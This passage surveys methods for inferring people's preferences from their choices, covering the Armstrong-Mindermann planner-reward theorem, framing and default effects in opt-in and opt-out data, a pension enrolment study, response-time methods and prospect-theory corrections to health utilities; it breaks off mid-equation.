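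The opposite of any account is also about as simple as the account itself. For any planner p, define −p as the planner that reverses the sign of the reward function before applying p, so that −p(R) = p(−R). Then

$$-p(-R) = p(R) = \pi$$

If an analyst finds a sensible pair (p, R) that fits Ruth's behaviour, the pair (−p, −R) fits equally well and is only two minus signs longer, yet it implies that Ruth wants the exact opposite.

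These results depend on the programming language. The shortest programs for the same task in two languages differ in length by at most a constant, the length of a translator, but that constant can be arbitrarily large. Someone could design a language in which the correct account of Ruth is the single character 0 and every other account is very long. The simplest account in that language would be correct, but the designer would have to know the correct account already. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore limit their claim to "reasonable" languages, in which operations such as applying a planner to a reward function or reversing a sign take short programs. Nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable in general, though it's hard to see how a usable language could require a long program to reverse a sign.

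Other measures of simplicity don't solve the problem. If we count running time as well as length, the rote account still does well, because it takes hardly longer to run than the policy itself. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but it would admit hybrids, in which Ruth acts by rote from Monday to Thursday and values whatever she does for the rest of the week.

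Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, with informal arguments but no proof, that the sensible account is more complex than the degenerate ones. One argument is that a sensible account has to record how strong each bias is in each situation. For example, Dan Ariely and colleagues found that the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Even if the conjecture is false, simplicity can't distinguish the sensible account from its opposite.

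The theorem also does not show that Ruth has no preferences or that nobody can discover them. People constantly judge what others want and when others are making mistakes, and these judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share beliefs about which goals are plausible and what counts as a mistake, and that they did not learn these beliefs from observed behaviour. Such beliefs are called *normative assumptions*.

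Evidence from inside a person's head might also help. For example, Alice might be playing poker against Bob with a hand that loses only if he holds one particular pair of cards. Bob has been playing very confidently. Alice calls, so they show their cards and the better hand takes the money. Perhaps she wants the money and has worked out that he is unlikely to hold that pair. Or perhaps she is attracted to Bob, hopes to flatter him by letting him win, and has concluded from his confidence that he will. The reward functions in these two cases are exact negatives of each other. An analyst who could follow her reasoning might see whether she was estimating her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner. But the analyst would need to know what the signals in her brain represent, which requires further assumptions.

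### When errors are only noise

The prospects for recovering preferences are much better if people usually choose what they prefer. In *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data* (a later version of *Preference Identification*), Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2017) imagine an experimenter who draws pairs of options at random and asks a subject to pick one from each. They assume that whenever the subject prefers one of the two, he picks it with a probability of more than one half. The probability can vary from pair to pair, and the experimenter doesn't need to know it. This assumption is weaker than the Boltzmann rule, which fixes the probability by a formula.

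The experimenter considers a set of possible rankings and picks the one that contradicts the fewest of the subject's choices. Chambers and colleagues prove that, with enough choices, this estimate is almost certain to be close to the subject's true ranking.

The proof assumes that no one is indifferent over a whole region of options. Someone indifferent between everything might choose anything, so no record of choices could rule out total indifference. The set of possible rankings also must not contain a sequence that approaches a ranking with such a region of indifference. Finally, the pairs of options must cover the whole range, and a randomly drawn pair should practically never be a tie.

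The number of choices required depends on how often the subject slips. Suppose he picks the better option 60% of the time. His true ranking then agrees with 60% of his choices. A wrong ranking that reverses a tenth of the pairs agrees with

$$0.9 \times 0.6 + 0.1 \times 0.4 = 0.58$$

or 58%, so the experimenter has to detect a gap of 2 percentage points. If he picked the better option 99% of the time, the gap would be 9.8 points. For sets of rankings that are not too rich, Chambers and colleagues show that the number of choices needed grows at most with one over the square of this gap. By that formula, the careless subject needs about 24 times as many choices as the careful one.

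The requirement that the better option wins more than half the time is an assumption about the planner. It rules out a Ruth who always picks the worst option, and one who would rather have salad but gives in to cake nine evenings out of ten. If Ruth really is giving in, the estimate will settle on cake, and more data won't help, just as it didn't with the ticked forms.

Machines often require numerical utilities as well as a ranking, and the numbers are harder to recover. In *Recovering Utility* (2023), Chambers, Echenique and Lambert show that utility functions fitted to more and more choices can converge to the wrong function, even when the theory allows only one function for each ranking. They avoid this problem by studying bets for money, where they can assume that people prefer a bet that pays more in every outcome.

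It also matters that the choices come from one person. Caliari and Petri (2024), in *Irrational Random Utility Models*, give an example with chicken, steak and frogs' legs. Half the diners rank chicken first, half rank steak first, and all rank frogs' legs last. The totals are 50% chicken and 50% steak, whether or not frogs' legs are on the menu. Now suppose instead that every diner switches between chicken and steak when frogs' legs appear, half in each direction. The totals are the same, although none of these diners has a consistent ranking. Everyone can switch without changing the totals only if the split is exactly even. If the totals were 51% and 49% on both menus, at least 2% of the diners would have to be consistent.

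### When the analyst knows how people choose

*Informational Requirements of Nudging* (Benkert and Netzer 2015, published in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 2018) shows that whether an analyst who knows exactly how people make systematic errors can recover their true preferences depends on the kind of error. The paper assumes that the analyst knows the rule that turns a person's true ranking and the frame into choices, and can observe the choices under every frame.

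Suppose a customer ranks four dishes in the order curry, soup, pie, salad. She reads the menu from the top and takes the first dish that is good enough, which for her means either of her two favourites. If neither is available, she takes whichever available dish she ranks highest. When both curry and soup are available, she always chooses whichever is listed first, as if she preferred it. The analyst can work out that these are her two favourites but can never learn which she likes more, so he can't say which menu would be best for her.

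Now suppose she orders online, where the site shows two dishes on the first page and two on the second. She picks the best available dish on the first page, and looks at the second page only if everything on the first has sold out. This also leads her to miss better dishes, but here the analyst can correct for it:

1. With soup and pie on the first page, her choices reveal that she prefers soup to pie and curry to salad. That leaves 6 of the 24 possible rankings.
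2. With soup and salad on the first page, they reveal that she prefers soup to salad and curry to pie. That leaves 4 rankings, and curry and soup are the top two in all of them.
3. The analyst now knows that curry and soup belong on the first page. If he puts them there, her choices will also reveal the rest of her ranking.

An analyst can recover the preference ranking of a customer who stops at the first page of a menu, but not that of one who stops at the first good dish, even though the two behave much alike. Benkert and Netzer prove that choices can identify the best frame for a person only if enough data would also identify the person's ranking. In some models, the analyst can't even establish that any one frame is worse than another. This happens when each new frame completely cancels the effect of the previous one, as with someone who always takes whichever of two options is the default.

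Even when a ranking can be recovered, doing so may take too long. Two or three frames are enough to recover the online customer's ranking, however many dishes there are, but in the worst models the number of observations needed grows with the number of possible rankings, which is 3,628,800 for ten dishes.

These results also assume that the analyst has the right rule. A rule is wrong if no ranking would produce the observed choices under it, but two different rules may both fit the same choices. Benkert and Netzer suggest using evidence other than the choices, such as eye-tracking or browsing records, which could show whether a customer ever opened the second page. They think some assumption of this kind is always necessary, even in standard economics.

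### Learning the bias from tasks with known goals

Choosing the wrong bias model can cause harm. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expecting it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline. The student underestimated how long the paper would take, but an analyst who assumes that the student overvalues immediate pleasure may infer that the student loves writing late into the night. A machine trying to help might then delete the draft so that the student can enjoy writing it again.

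Shah and colleagues therefore tried to learn the planner from data. They simulated agents that moved around a 14-by-14 grid in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. One agent planned perfectly, and the others had biases, such as seeing only a few steps ahead, overvaluing the near future, or being too confident that each move would succeed. Every agent also had a noisy version, which made twelve in all.

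The researchers assumed that an agent plans in the same way on all similar tasks. This assumption is not enough to identify the agent's goals, because an agent that pursues a goal perfectly behaves just like one that pursues the opposite goal as badly as possible. They tried two ways of telling these agents apart. In the first, they gave the program the agent's true goals for 7,000 tasks. The program trained a neural network to imitate the agent's planning, then used it to infer the agent's goals on 1,000 other tasks. In the second, they gave the program none of the agent's goals but assumed that the agent was close to perfect. The program started with a network that imitated a perfect planner, then adjusted the planner and the inferred goals together.

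To score each method, Shah and colleagues had an ideal planner pursue the inferred goals and measured what share of the available true reward it collected. The method with known goals averaged 89.5% and the near-perfect starting point about 85%. Assuming a Boltzmann planner gave 79.7%, and assuming a perfect one gave 67.0%. With neither known goals nor the near-perfect starting point, the program scored close to zero, as the theorem suggests.

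Shah and colleagues were still pessimistic, because a neural network only approximates planning. For the perfect agent, an exact planning formula scored 98.1%, compared with 86.9% and 86.2% for the two learned planners. They concluded that this loss is much larger than the benefit of learning a bias. Their full results seem more favourable to learning. The exact formula did very well on most agents without noise, even biased ones, but scored only 8.7% on the agent whose only defect was noise. Its average over all twelve agents was 71.9%, well below the learned planners' averages.

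To use this approach on Ruth, an analyst would watch her on tasks where her goals are obvious, such as catching a train to a friend's wedding, and assume that she makes the same kinds of errors with dessert. Shah and colleagues call this assumption of a single planner very strong, since people may have different biases in different tasks. They tested the approach only on simulated agents, whose true goals they had written themselves.

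### Intervening as well as watching

In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) ask whether an observer can do better by changing what happens to a person than by only watching. In their model, a user repeatedly picks one of several slot machines with unknown payout rates. The user updates their beliefs after every result and picks each machine with the probability they currently assign to it being the best. The observer sees the picks but not the payouts.

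Suppose that a biased user registers a win as a win with probability *u*, and a loss as a win with probability *v*. A machine that really pays out at rate μ then seems to pay out at rate

$$\nu = u\mu + v(1-\mu)$$

With *u* = 0.75 and *v* = 0.15, a machine that pays out 60% of the time seems to a biased user to pay out 51% of the time. An unbiased user whose machine really pays out 51% of the time has the same experiences, forms the same beliefs and makes each pick with the same probability. Biechy and colleagues prove that no observer can use the picks to tell the two users apart, however long the record. In their simulations, even the best possible method guessed correctly only about half the time.

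A user with confirmation bias who trusts a machine tends to see its losses as wins, and does so more often as trust grows. Here the observer can force the trusted machine to lose. Suppose a biased user and an unbiased user both start with a belief equivalent to having seen five wins and one loss, so they expect the machine to pay out 5/6 of the time, or 83%. After 16 forced losses, the unbiased user expects 5/22, or 23%, and will probably leave. A biased user who saw every loss as a win expects 21/22, or 95%, and stays.

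According to the theorem, a finite run of forced losses makes a biased user's next pick reveal the bias with any chosen accuracy, provided the user trusts the machine enough at the start. In one simulated case, the guaranteed run was 260 losses, but 16 were enough to classify users correctly 95% of the time. A gentler method let users pick freely and intervened only when they chose the trusted machine. It took 27 rounds but imposed an average of 9.6 losses on unbiased users, compared with 16.1 under the forced method.

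The two theorems concern different biases, so they don't show that intervention works in exactly the cases where observation fails. Biechy and colleagues leave open whether an observer could detect confirmation bias just by watching. Forced losses also reveal nothing about a user with the fixed misperception if that user never mistakes a loss for a win (*v* = 0).

Intervention doesn't get around Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem either, because their analyst already knows what Ruth would do under any intervention. Intervention works here because the observer has assumed that the user is one of two types, both of whom want to win. All the users were simulated. Biechy and colleagues acknowledge that 16 failures in a row would drive real people away, and they think observers should never fabricate results. A real test would need volunteers and true evidence that they could check. For Ruth,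 that might mean keeping cake out of the house for a fortnight, with her consent, and asking whether she missed it.

### Assumptions an analyst can add

Behaviour can count against some of these assumptions, but others also need evidence from outside it.

- *People usually pick what they prefer.* It counts against this if they pay to remove an option that they keep choosing, or if most of them reverse their choice once they understand it.
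- *People make one particular kind of error.* The analyst should doubt this if the bias model predicts badly in new situations, or if another model predicts equally well but implies different preferences.
- *A person plans in the same way across tasks.* This looks doubtful if the person makes different errors on two tasks whose goals are known.
- *The goal of some tasks is known.* The person may have another aim, as Alice does if she wants Bob to win. Private choices or a change in the stakes may expose it.
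- *Some goals are too implausible to consider.* The analyst should reconsider if people understand the consequences and still stand by the choice, or if people from another culture find the goal quite ordinary.
- *Some feature of the presentation has no effect on how good the outcome is.* Evidence that the feature carried information, or that changing a default took real effort, would count against this.
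- *Eye movements, browsing records or brain activity show how someone chose.* This fails if the same signal accompanies different ways of choosing.
- *The person fits one of a few rival models.* An intervention can expose a mistake here if the person reacts in a way that none of the models predicted, for example by giving up in annoyance.

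## Recovering preferences when framing changes the choice

Suppose an internet company wants permission to use its customers' data for targeted advertising. When customers have to tick a box to give permission (opt-in), 40% give it. When they have to tick a box to refuse (opt-out), 65% give permission. If the company treats these answers as preferences, it will conclude from the opt-in form that most customers want privacy, and from the opt-out form that most are happy to share.

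In *Which Way To Nudge?*, Goldin (2015) describes the dilemma that framing effects create for policymakers. Policymakers can use a default or some other nudge to steer people towards the option those people like best. But the nudge changes what people choose, so policymakers can't learn which option people like best just by watching their choices.

The company could show both forms to the same customers and question those who gave different answers. But each customer usually sees only one form, so nobody knows who would have answered differently on the other. Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, use this hypothetical company to show how much an analyst can still work out.

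### Four assumptions about the forms

Economists usually describe a choice by listing the available options. Salant and Rubinstein (2008), in *(A, f): Choice with Frames*, add a second item, so that a choice problem becomes a pair (A, f). A is the set of options, here sharing and refusing, and f is the frame, here the form. Goldin and Reck make four assumptions about it:

- *The form does not change what customers want.* Someone who picks hot chocolate in winter and ice cream in summer is not showing a framing effect, because the weather changes which one they would enjoy. A tedious opt-out procedure does count as a frame, even if avoiding it is sensible, provided that customers feel the same about the result.
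- *Chance decides which form a customer sees.* Otherwise the two groups might differ because they contain different sorts of people.
- *Customers who would give the same answer on both forms prefer that answer.* These are the consistent choosers. Ordinary revealed preference assumes the same about everybody.
- *The form pulls everyone it affects in the same direction.* Some customers may share only when sharing is the default, but nobody shares only when it isn't.

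With these assumptions, the analyst can count the consistent choosers without identifying them. Anyone who gives permission on the opt-in form has gone against the default. That person would also give permission on the opt-out form, where the default favours it, and so must prefer sharing. They make up 40% of customers. By the same argument, the 35% who refuse on the opt-out form would refuse on either form. Because chance decided who saw which form, both percentages apply to the whole customer base. So 75% of customers are consistent, and the share of them who prefer sharing is

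$$\frac{0.40}{0.40 + 0.35} \approx 0.53$$

The other 25% follow the default, so we cannot tell from their answers what they want. The proportion of all customers who prefer sharing is therefore between 40%, if none of this group would like to share, and 65%, if all of them would.

Researchers often deal with wording effects by showing each version to half the respondents and averaging the results, which here gives 52.5%. This in effect assumes that the people who follow the form split evenly. Goldin and Reck point out that this assumption can change the outcome of a vote. In a referendum that needs a two-thirds majority, for example, 56% of voters might support the proposal under either wording, 24% might oppose it under either, and 20% might follow the wording. Randomising the wording would produce 66% in favour, so the proposal would fail even though 70% of voters with a settled view support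 it.

### When some people resist the default

A ticked box may also make people suspicious. Some customers might share when the company asks politely but refuse when it seems to be trying to trick them. The analyst would mistake these contrarians for consistent choosers, because they go against the default on whichever form they see. The same records, 40% and 65%, fit very different numbers of contrarians:

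| Contrarians | Always share | Always refuse | Follow the default | Customers who might prefer sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40% | 35% | 25% | 40–65% |
| 20% | 20% | 15% | 45% | 20–85% |
| 35% | 5% | 0% | 60% | 5–100% |

Without the assumption that the form pulls everyone the same way, the range for the whole customer base widens from 40–65% to 5–100%. The estimate for consistent choosers is more robust. Contrarians add equally to the apparent sharers and the apparent refusers, which moves the estimate towards one half, so the true figure among consistent choosers is at least 53% and could be as high as 100%.

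Most people may even choose one option under both frames while most prefer the other. An analyst can't rule out contrarians, people who choose an option only when it isn't the default, without seeing the same people under both forms. But if a group of customers shares less often when sharing is the default, that group must include some contrarians.

### What do the people who follow the default want?

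Everything beyond the range of 40–65% depends on whether customers who follow the default resemble those who don't. Let Y\* be 1 for a customer who prefers sharing and 0 for one who doesn't, and let C be 1 for a consistent customer and 0 otherwise. Goldin and Reck write the share of all customers who prefer sharing as

$$E[Y^*] = E[Y^* \mid C = 1] - \frac{\mathrm{cov}(Y^*, C)}{E[C]}$$

E means an average over customers, so the first term on the right is the 53% and E[C] is the 75%. The covariance is positive if people who want to share are more likely than others to be consistent. For example, if 25 of every 100 customers follow the default and 10 of those 25 would like to share, then 50% of all customers would like to share. The covariance is then 0.40 − (0.50 × 0.75) = 0.025, and the formula subtracts 0.025/0.75, or about 3 percentage points, from the 53%.

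The records don't contain this covariance, because nobody knows what the followers want. But an analyst doesn't need a complete theory of why people follow defaults, because any two theories that imply the same covariance lead to the same answer.

Some people may stick with the default because they never bother with forms. If that habit is unrelated to their views on privacy, the covariance is zero and the 53% figure holds for the whole population. Or people may go against a default only when the result matters enough to be worth the trouble. If those who prefer privacy care intensely and those who prefer sharing care only mildly, many who prefer sharing will leave the opt-in box empty. The consistent group will then contain too many people who prefer privacy, and the true share who prefer sharing will be above 53%.

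One way to adjust for such differences is to match people on traits that the analyst can observe. Suppose half the customers are graduates, who care more about privacy and pay more attention to forms:

| | Share under opt-in | Share under opt-out | Consistent | Consistent customers who prefer sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduates | 30% | 40% | 90% | 33% |
| Others | 50% | 90% | 60% | 83% |
| All | 40% | 65% | 75% | 53% |

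Graduates are half of the customers but 60% of the consistent ones, so the 53% estimate gives their views too much weight. Weighting graduates and non-graduates equally raises the estimate to 58%. This adjustment is valid only if, among people with the same education, those who follow the default want the same things as those who don't. That is a strong assumption when the only trait adjusted for is as crude as having a degree.

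Another approach is to change how easily the form sways people. Goldin and Reck use the term *decision quality instrument* for anything that does this without changing what people want. Their suggestions include time pressure and making people memorise a ten-digit number before they choose. Suppose the 40% and 65% came from customers in a hurry, and that with more time, 45% share under opt-in and 50% under opt-out. Then 95% are consistent, and 47% of those prefer sharing.

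The extra time made another 20% of customers consistent, but the proportion who consistently share rose by only 5 points. So just a quarter of the customers who followed the default only when rushed wanted to share. Because only 5% still follow the form when they have time, between 45% and 50% of all customers must prefer sharing. If these were the same customers as in the table above, the matching estimate of 58% would be too high, and the followers must have differed from the others in some way that matching on education didn't account for.

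For this to work, extra time must not make anyone easier to sway, and it must not change anyone's mind about privacy. The second condition could easily fail if customers spend the time reading the privacy policy.

### Who wants a pension?

Goldin and Reck applied their method to 9,887 employees of a large American health care and insurance firm. Until April 1998, new employees joined the firm's retirement plan only if they signed up. After that, the firm enrolled them automatically, with contributions of 3% of salary, unless they opted out. Under both rules, the firm added 50 cents to each dollar an employee contributed, up to 6% of salary.

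Under the opt-in rule 49.1% of employees joined, and under the opt-out rule 85.9% did. So 14.1% stayed out even when they had to say so, 63.2% were consistent, and 77.7% of the consistent employees preferred to enrol. What the firm's whole workforce wanted depends on the assumptions:

| Assumption | Followers of the default who prefer to enrol | All employees who prefer to enrol |
|---|---|---|
| Some employees may resist the default | 0–100% | 35.0–100% |
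| Nobody resists the default | 0–100% | 49.1–85.9% |
| Also, wanting to enrol and being consistent go together, if they are related at all | 0–77.7% | 49.1–77.7% |
| Followers want the same as consistent employees of the same income, age, sex and race | 70.9% | 75.0% |
| Within each such group, people follow the default when they have little at stake | 56.1% | 69.2% |
| Followers want the same as consistent employees in general | 77.7% | 77.7% |

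The first row is surprising, since nearly half of the employees joined without help from a default. But the figure would fall to 35% only if there were many contrarians, and Goldin and Reck found that participation rose in every demographic group when enrolment became automatic. Their finding makes a large number of contrarians unlikely, though it doesn't prove that there were none.

They also found that groups with a larger share of consistent employees had a larger share who preferred to enrol. Employees earning over $50,000 were about 40 percentage points more likely to be consistent than those earning under $20,000, and the consistent high earners were about 41 points more likely to prefer enrolment than the consistent low earners. So people swayed by the default seem to be less keen on the pension than those who aren't, which makes the last row of the table hard to believe. The estimates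 of 70.9% and 56.1% seem more plausible for the followers. Even the lower estimate implies that automatic enrolment gave most of the people it moved what they wanted.

The firm didn't assign its rules at random, but employees hired before and after the change were similar in the traits it recorded. It is harder to be sure that the default didn't change what they wanted. If employees took the 3% rate as advice, those hired under the old rule should have moved towards it, but they didn't.

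In *The golden halo of defaults in simple choices*, Sullivan, Breslav and colleagues combined eye-tracking with models of the decision process. They found that defaults changed what people attended to and how they valued the options, rather than prompting quick rule-of-thumb choices. Goldin and Reck's method still applies if the default makes an option look better only while someone is choosing, but not if people go on to value the option more after they have it, because then the default has changed what they want.

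A headcount also doesn't measure how much each person gains or loses. Automatic enrolment might suit 56% of the people it moves and badly hurt the other 44%, who may need the cash for rent. Goldin and Reck show how to estimate these gains and losses if the analyst can also vary the price of an option. Repeating the correction at each price produces a demand curve without the framing effect. To work out who gains from a new default, the analyst must further assume that the people most willing to pay under one frame are also the most willing under the other.

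### Asking without a default

An employer can also remove the default and require an answer. Laibson (2010), in *Revealed Preferences, Normative Preferences and Behavioral Welfare Economics*, gives these participation rates for a typical firm after an employee's first year:

| Enrolment rule | Participation |
|---|---|
| Employees must sign up | 40% |
| Employees sign up by ticking one box | 50% |
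| Employees must say yes or no | 70% |
| The firm enrols employees unless they opt out | 90% |

Laibson asks which of these is the preference that society should act on, and thinks that data alone can't settle it. Goldin and Reck's method narrows down the answer. When 40% of employees join under opt-in and 10% leave under opt-out, half make the same choice under either default, and 80% of that half want to enrol. The share of all employees who want to enrol lies between 40% and 90%.

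If we assume that people who must say yes or no choose what they want, then 70% of all employees want to enrol. Consistent employees account for 40 of those 70 percentage points. The other 30 must come from the half who follow the default, so 60% of them want to enrol, compared with 80% of consistent employees. The insurance firm showed the same pattern, but these figures can't confirm it because they are round numbers for a typical employer.

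There is some reason to trust the choices people make when they are required to choose. At a company that required new employees to choose a savings rate, they immediately chose rates that employees under the ordinary opt-in rule took about three years to reach. The requirement seems to have brought forward a decision people were going to make anyway. But a deadline can also lead people to choose hastily, and requiring a choice doesn't correct any misunderstanding they have about pensions.

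### Using the time people take to answer

Often there is no neutral way to ask. A person who dies without having said anything about organ donation either becomes a donor or doesn't. In *Time is Knowledge*, Benkert, Liu and Netzer (2024) instead propose using the time people take to answer. People generally decide faster when their preference is stronger, so a slow answer suggests the choice was close.

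A customer of the internet company who is indifferent about sharing will accept the default, so she shares on the opt-out form and refuses on the opt-in form. Benkert and colleagues assume that the two defaults influence her equally strongly and that she takes the same time to accept either one. Under these assumptions, anyone whose true preference matches the default, whether for sharing on the opt-out form or for privacy on the opt-in form, will accept it faster than she does.

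Together, these two groups make up all the customers. The analyst therefore looks for a cut-off time at which the shares of people who have accepted the default on each form add up to 100%. With no cut-off, they add up to 65% + 60% = 125%, because some people on each form accept the default even though they prefer the other option. Suppose that within nine seconds, 52% have agreed to share on the opt-out form and 48% have refused on the opt-in form. Then 52% of customers prefer sharing. The analyst doesn't need to know how strong the defaults are, or exactly how preference affects speed.

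Benkert and colleagues tested this on an experiment by Marta Serra-Garcia and Nora Szech, who asked about 600 people whether they intended to get a COVID-19 vaccine. Some people saw a form on which getting the vaccine was the default, others saw one on which not getting it was, and the rest had no default. The share who chose to remain unvaccinated was 30.3% when vaccination was the default, 34.2% when it wasn't, and 33.5% with no default. Using only the two groups with defaults, each method tried to predict the 33.5%:

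| Method | Predicted share unvaccinated |
|---|---|
| Response times | 33.8% |
| Averaging the two defaults | 32.3% |
| Goldin and Reck, assuming that followers resemble consistent people | 31.5% |

Response times gave the best prediction, but the evidence is weak. With roughly 200 people in each group, chance could easily move any of these percentages by three points, which is more than the gap between the best and worst predictions. The percentages under the two defaults were less than four points apart. Benkert and colleagues also redrew the two default groups from the data 5,000 times, and response times came closest to the target in 56.7% of the draws. But they kept the target fixed at 33.5%, so this result doesn't account for uncertainty about the target.

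The comparison is also a little unfair to Goldin and Reck. They don't recommend assuming that followers resemble everyone else, and their range of 30.3% to 34.2% contains the right answer.

Speed can also be a misleading sign of how strongly people prefer an option. People very quickly choose a trip to Paris plus a dollar over the same trip without the dollar because the comparison is easy, although they hardly care about the dollar. Some people also read slowly, so Benkert and colleagues compared each person's time on the vaccine question with their time on the rest of the survey. Adjusting for reading speed would not help if one default influenced choices more than the other.

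### Counting only choices that never conflict

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, rank one option above another only if the person never chooses the second, under any frame, when the first is available. By this rule, a customer who refuses on both forms is better off with privacy. For a customer who follows the default, neither option ranks above the other, and Bernheim and Rangel accept that ambiguity rather than guess what the customer wants.

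Their reason is that choices deserve respect in themselves, not because they reveal a hidden ranking. They prove that their ranking never runs in a circle, so any finite menu contains at least one option that no other option beats. They also prove that any rule that ranks more pairs of options must sometimes overrule a choice the person made.

The drawback is that the rule may rank very little. Imagine a shopper who buys strawberry jam whenever the shop stocks only one other flavour, but buys nothing when it stocks thirty. He may want the jam but be overwhelmed by the choice, or he may be better off without it. Bernheim and Rangel's rule can't rank strawberry jam above nothing, and observing him in more shops can only remove comparisons.

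To draw sharper conclusions about preferences, Bernheim and Rangel let the analyst discard choices in which the person misunderstood the options. If someone picks one option after hearing the options described and another after reading only part of the description because the room was too dark, the analyst has reason to discard the second choice. Similarly, when American visitors to Britain step into the road after looking only to the left, their choice is not evidence that they want to be hit. Bernheim and Rangel define a mistake as a suspect choice of this kind that conflicts with choices the person made under better conditions. A quiz on the facts, or the person's own statement that they had missed something, could justify discarding a choice.

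A ranking built from choices that never conflict can also reflect the order in which a person notices the options, not just her preferences. Salant and Rubinstein describe a person who considers only the first few options that catch her attention and takes the best of those. Suppose she is choosing a kettle from a list, reading from the top, and the glass one is listed above the steel one. If she prefers steel, she buys glass when she looks at one kettle and steel when she looks at two, so the analyst can't rank them. If she prefers glass, she buys glass every time. The analyst can therefore rank two kettles only when her preference matches their order on the list. Another shopper who preferred the kettles in the order of this list, but noticed them in the order of the first shopper's preferences, would produce exactly the same ranking.

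The remedy is to record the frame along with the choice. If the analyst knows how many kettles a shopper looked at, her purchases after looking at one reveal what catches her attention, and her purchases after looking at two reveal what she likes. Bernheim and Rangel's ranking discards this information because it treats every frame alike. But using the information requires the right theory of how the frame affects choices.

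### More than two options

Online shops may put a "best-seller" badge on any of their hundreds of products. In *Frame-Dependent Random Utility*, Cheung and Masatlioglu (2025) assume that a badge makes a product seem better to each customer, by an amount that varies from person to person, and doesn't affect how other products seem. They ask whether sales figures alone can contradict this assumption.

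Suppose that 70% of customers buy product *a* when nothing has a badge, 45% when only *b* has one, 45% when only *c* has one, and 10% when both do. Ordinary competition can't explain this pattern. Each badge on its own draws away 25% of customers. Anyone who stays with *a* against each badge separately should also stay with it against both, so the two badges together can draw away at most 50%. At least 20% should still buy *a*, but only 10% do.

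An analyst who found such figures would have to give up the assumption that each badge works separately. Perhaps a product without a badge looks inferior when all the others have one. But even data that pass the test don't show which valuation should count. An honest badge may make the customer's opinion of the product more accurate.

### Mistakes that survive every frame

All of these methods can miss a mistake that people make under every frame the analyst has observed. Goldin and Reck give present bias as an example. Suppose people can have €100 today or €120 in a month, and an experimenter randomly makes one of these the default. If 70% take the €100 when it's the default and 50% take it when it isn't, then 80% of people are consistent, and 62.5% of those appear to prefer the €100.

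But this method corrects only for the effect of the default, not for impatience. Suppose that three-fifths of the 50% of people who always take the €100 would wait if the choice were between €100 in a year and €120 in thirteen months. If their more patient view is the one that should count, only the remaining 20% of people really prefer the earlier payment, which is a quarter of the 80% who choose consistently.

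An experimenter who suspects present bias can vary the delay as well as the default. Goldin and Reck suggest correcting for the default separately at each delay, then comparing the results to measure the bias. This method requires the experimenter to think of present bias beforehand.

The pension data may contain a mistake of this kind. Among employees under 30 who earned less than $20,000, most of the consistent ones preferred not to enrol, but present bias might have kept them out under both rules. Present bias would distort the estimates if it made people undervalue a pension when they filled in the form, but not if it only made them put off the paperwork, because those who did act would still choose what they wanted.

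A more innocent explanation is that some employees expected to leave the firm. Employees kept the firm's contributions only if they stayed for two years, so the plan was worth much less to someone who expected to leave. Goldin and Reck found that demographic groups with more people still at the firm after two years had a stronger preference for enrolment, and that this relationship accounted for over 90% of the variation between groups. They find this reassuring, and it does suggest that many of those who did not enrol had a good reason. But the groups that left early may also have been the most impatient, which would produce the same pattern. Offering employees the chance to commit now to joining in a year's time would help to separate the two explanations, since someone who expects to leave would still say no.

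## Correcting measured preferences with prospect theory

Suppose an operation would either cure a woman's chronic back pain or kill her. She would have it if the chance of dying were 1%, and refuse if it were 30%. At 10% she can't decide. Health economists use this kind of question, called the *standard gamble*, to put a number on a state of health. They set full health at 1 and death at 0. If she chooses by expected utility, which multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability, the operation is worth

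$$0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 0 = 0.90$$

Since she is indifferent, living with the pain must also be worth 0.90. Health services multiply numbers like this by years of life to get quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), which they use to compare treatments. Ten years with her back pain would count as nine QALYs.

But the 0.90 may reflect her attitude to risk as much as how bad she finds her back problem. She might treat a 10% chance of death as if it were larger, or care more about losing what she has than about gaining something of equal value. Rewording the question may not help, because the same tendencies could affect her answer to every version. But an analyst who knows roughly how strong these tendencies are can correct her answer for them and estimate the value she puts on her health.

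### How prospect theory describes choice

Prospect theory dates from 1979 and describes how people actually choose between gambles. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, revised their original version and estimated its parameters. In their model, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a *reference point*, usually what they have now. With the median estimates filled in, the value of gaining or losing *x* dollars is

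$$v(x) = \begin{cases} x^{0.88} & \text{if } x \ge 0 \\ -2.25\,(-x)^{0.88} & \text{if } x < 0 \end{cases}$$

The exponent 0.88 makes each extra dollar matter a little less, so a gain of $200 is worth about 1.84 times as much as a gain of $100. The loss aversion coefficient, usually written λ, is 2.25, so a loss counts 2.25 times as much as a gain of the same size.

People in the model also replace each probability *p* with a weight:

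$$w(p) = \frac{p^{\gamma}}{\left(p^{\gamma} + (1-p)^{\gamma}\right)^{1/\gamma}}$$

The median estimate of γ was 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. If γ were 1, the weight would equal the probability. With γ at 0.61, a 1% chance of a gain gets a weight of 0.055 and a 90% chance gets only 0.71. To value a gamble with one gain and one loss, the model multiplies the value of each by its weight and adds the results.

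These estimates came from 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford, who each spent three hours choosing between gambles and sure amounts of money. The median student thought a 95% chance of winning $100 was worth $78, and a 5% chance was worth $14. A 95% chance of losing $100 was as bad as losing $84 for certain, and a 5% chance as bad as losing $8. So the students were cautious about likely gains and took risks to avoid likely losses, but they took risks for unlikely gains and were cautious about unlikely losses. Twenty-two of the 25 showed this whole pattern. The answers to the disease problem, where people gambled more when the outcomes were described as deaths, fit the same theory.

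### Running the model backwards

Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker (2001), in *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory to Improve the Prescriptive Use*, proposed using these estimates to correct utilities measured in medicine. They assume that the patient has a stable value for each state of health, and that loss aversion and probability weighting distort her answers about it.

Let *u* be the value of living with back pain, and suppose the patient takes her present state as the reference point. A cure is then a gain of 1 − *u*, and death is a loss of *u*. She is indifferent when the weighted gain equals the weighted loss:

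$$w^{+}(0.9)\,(1-u) = 2.25\,w^{-}(0.1)\,u$$

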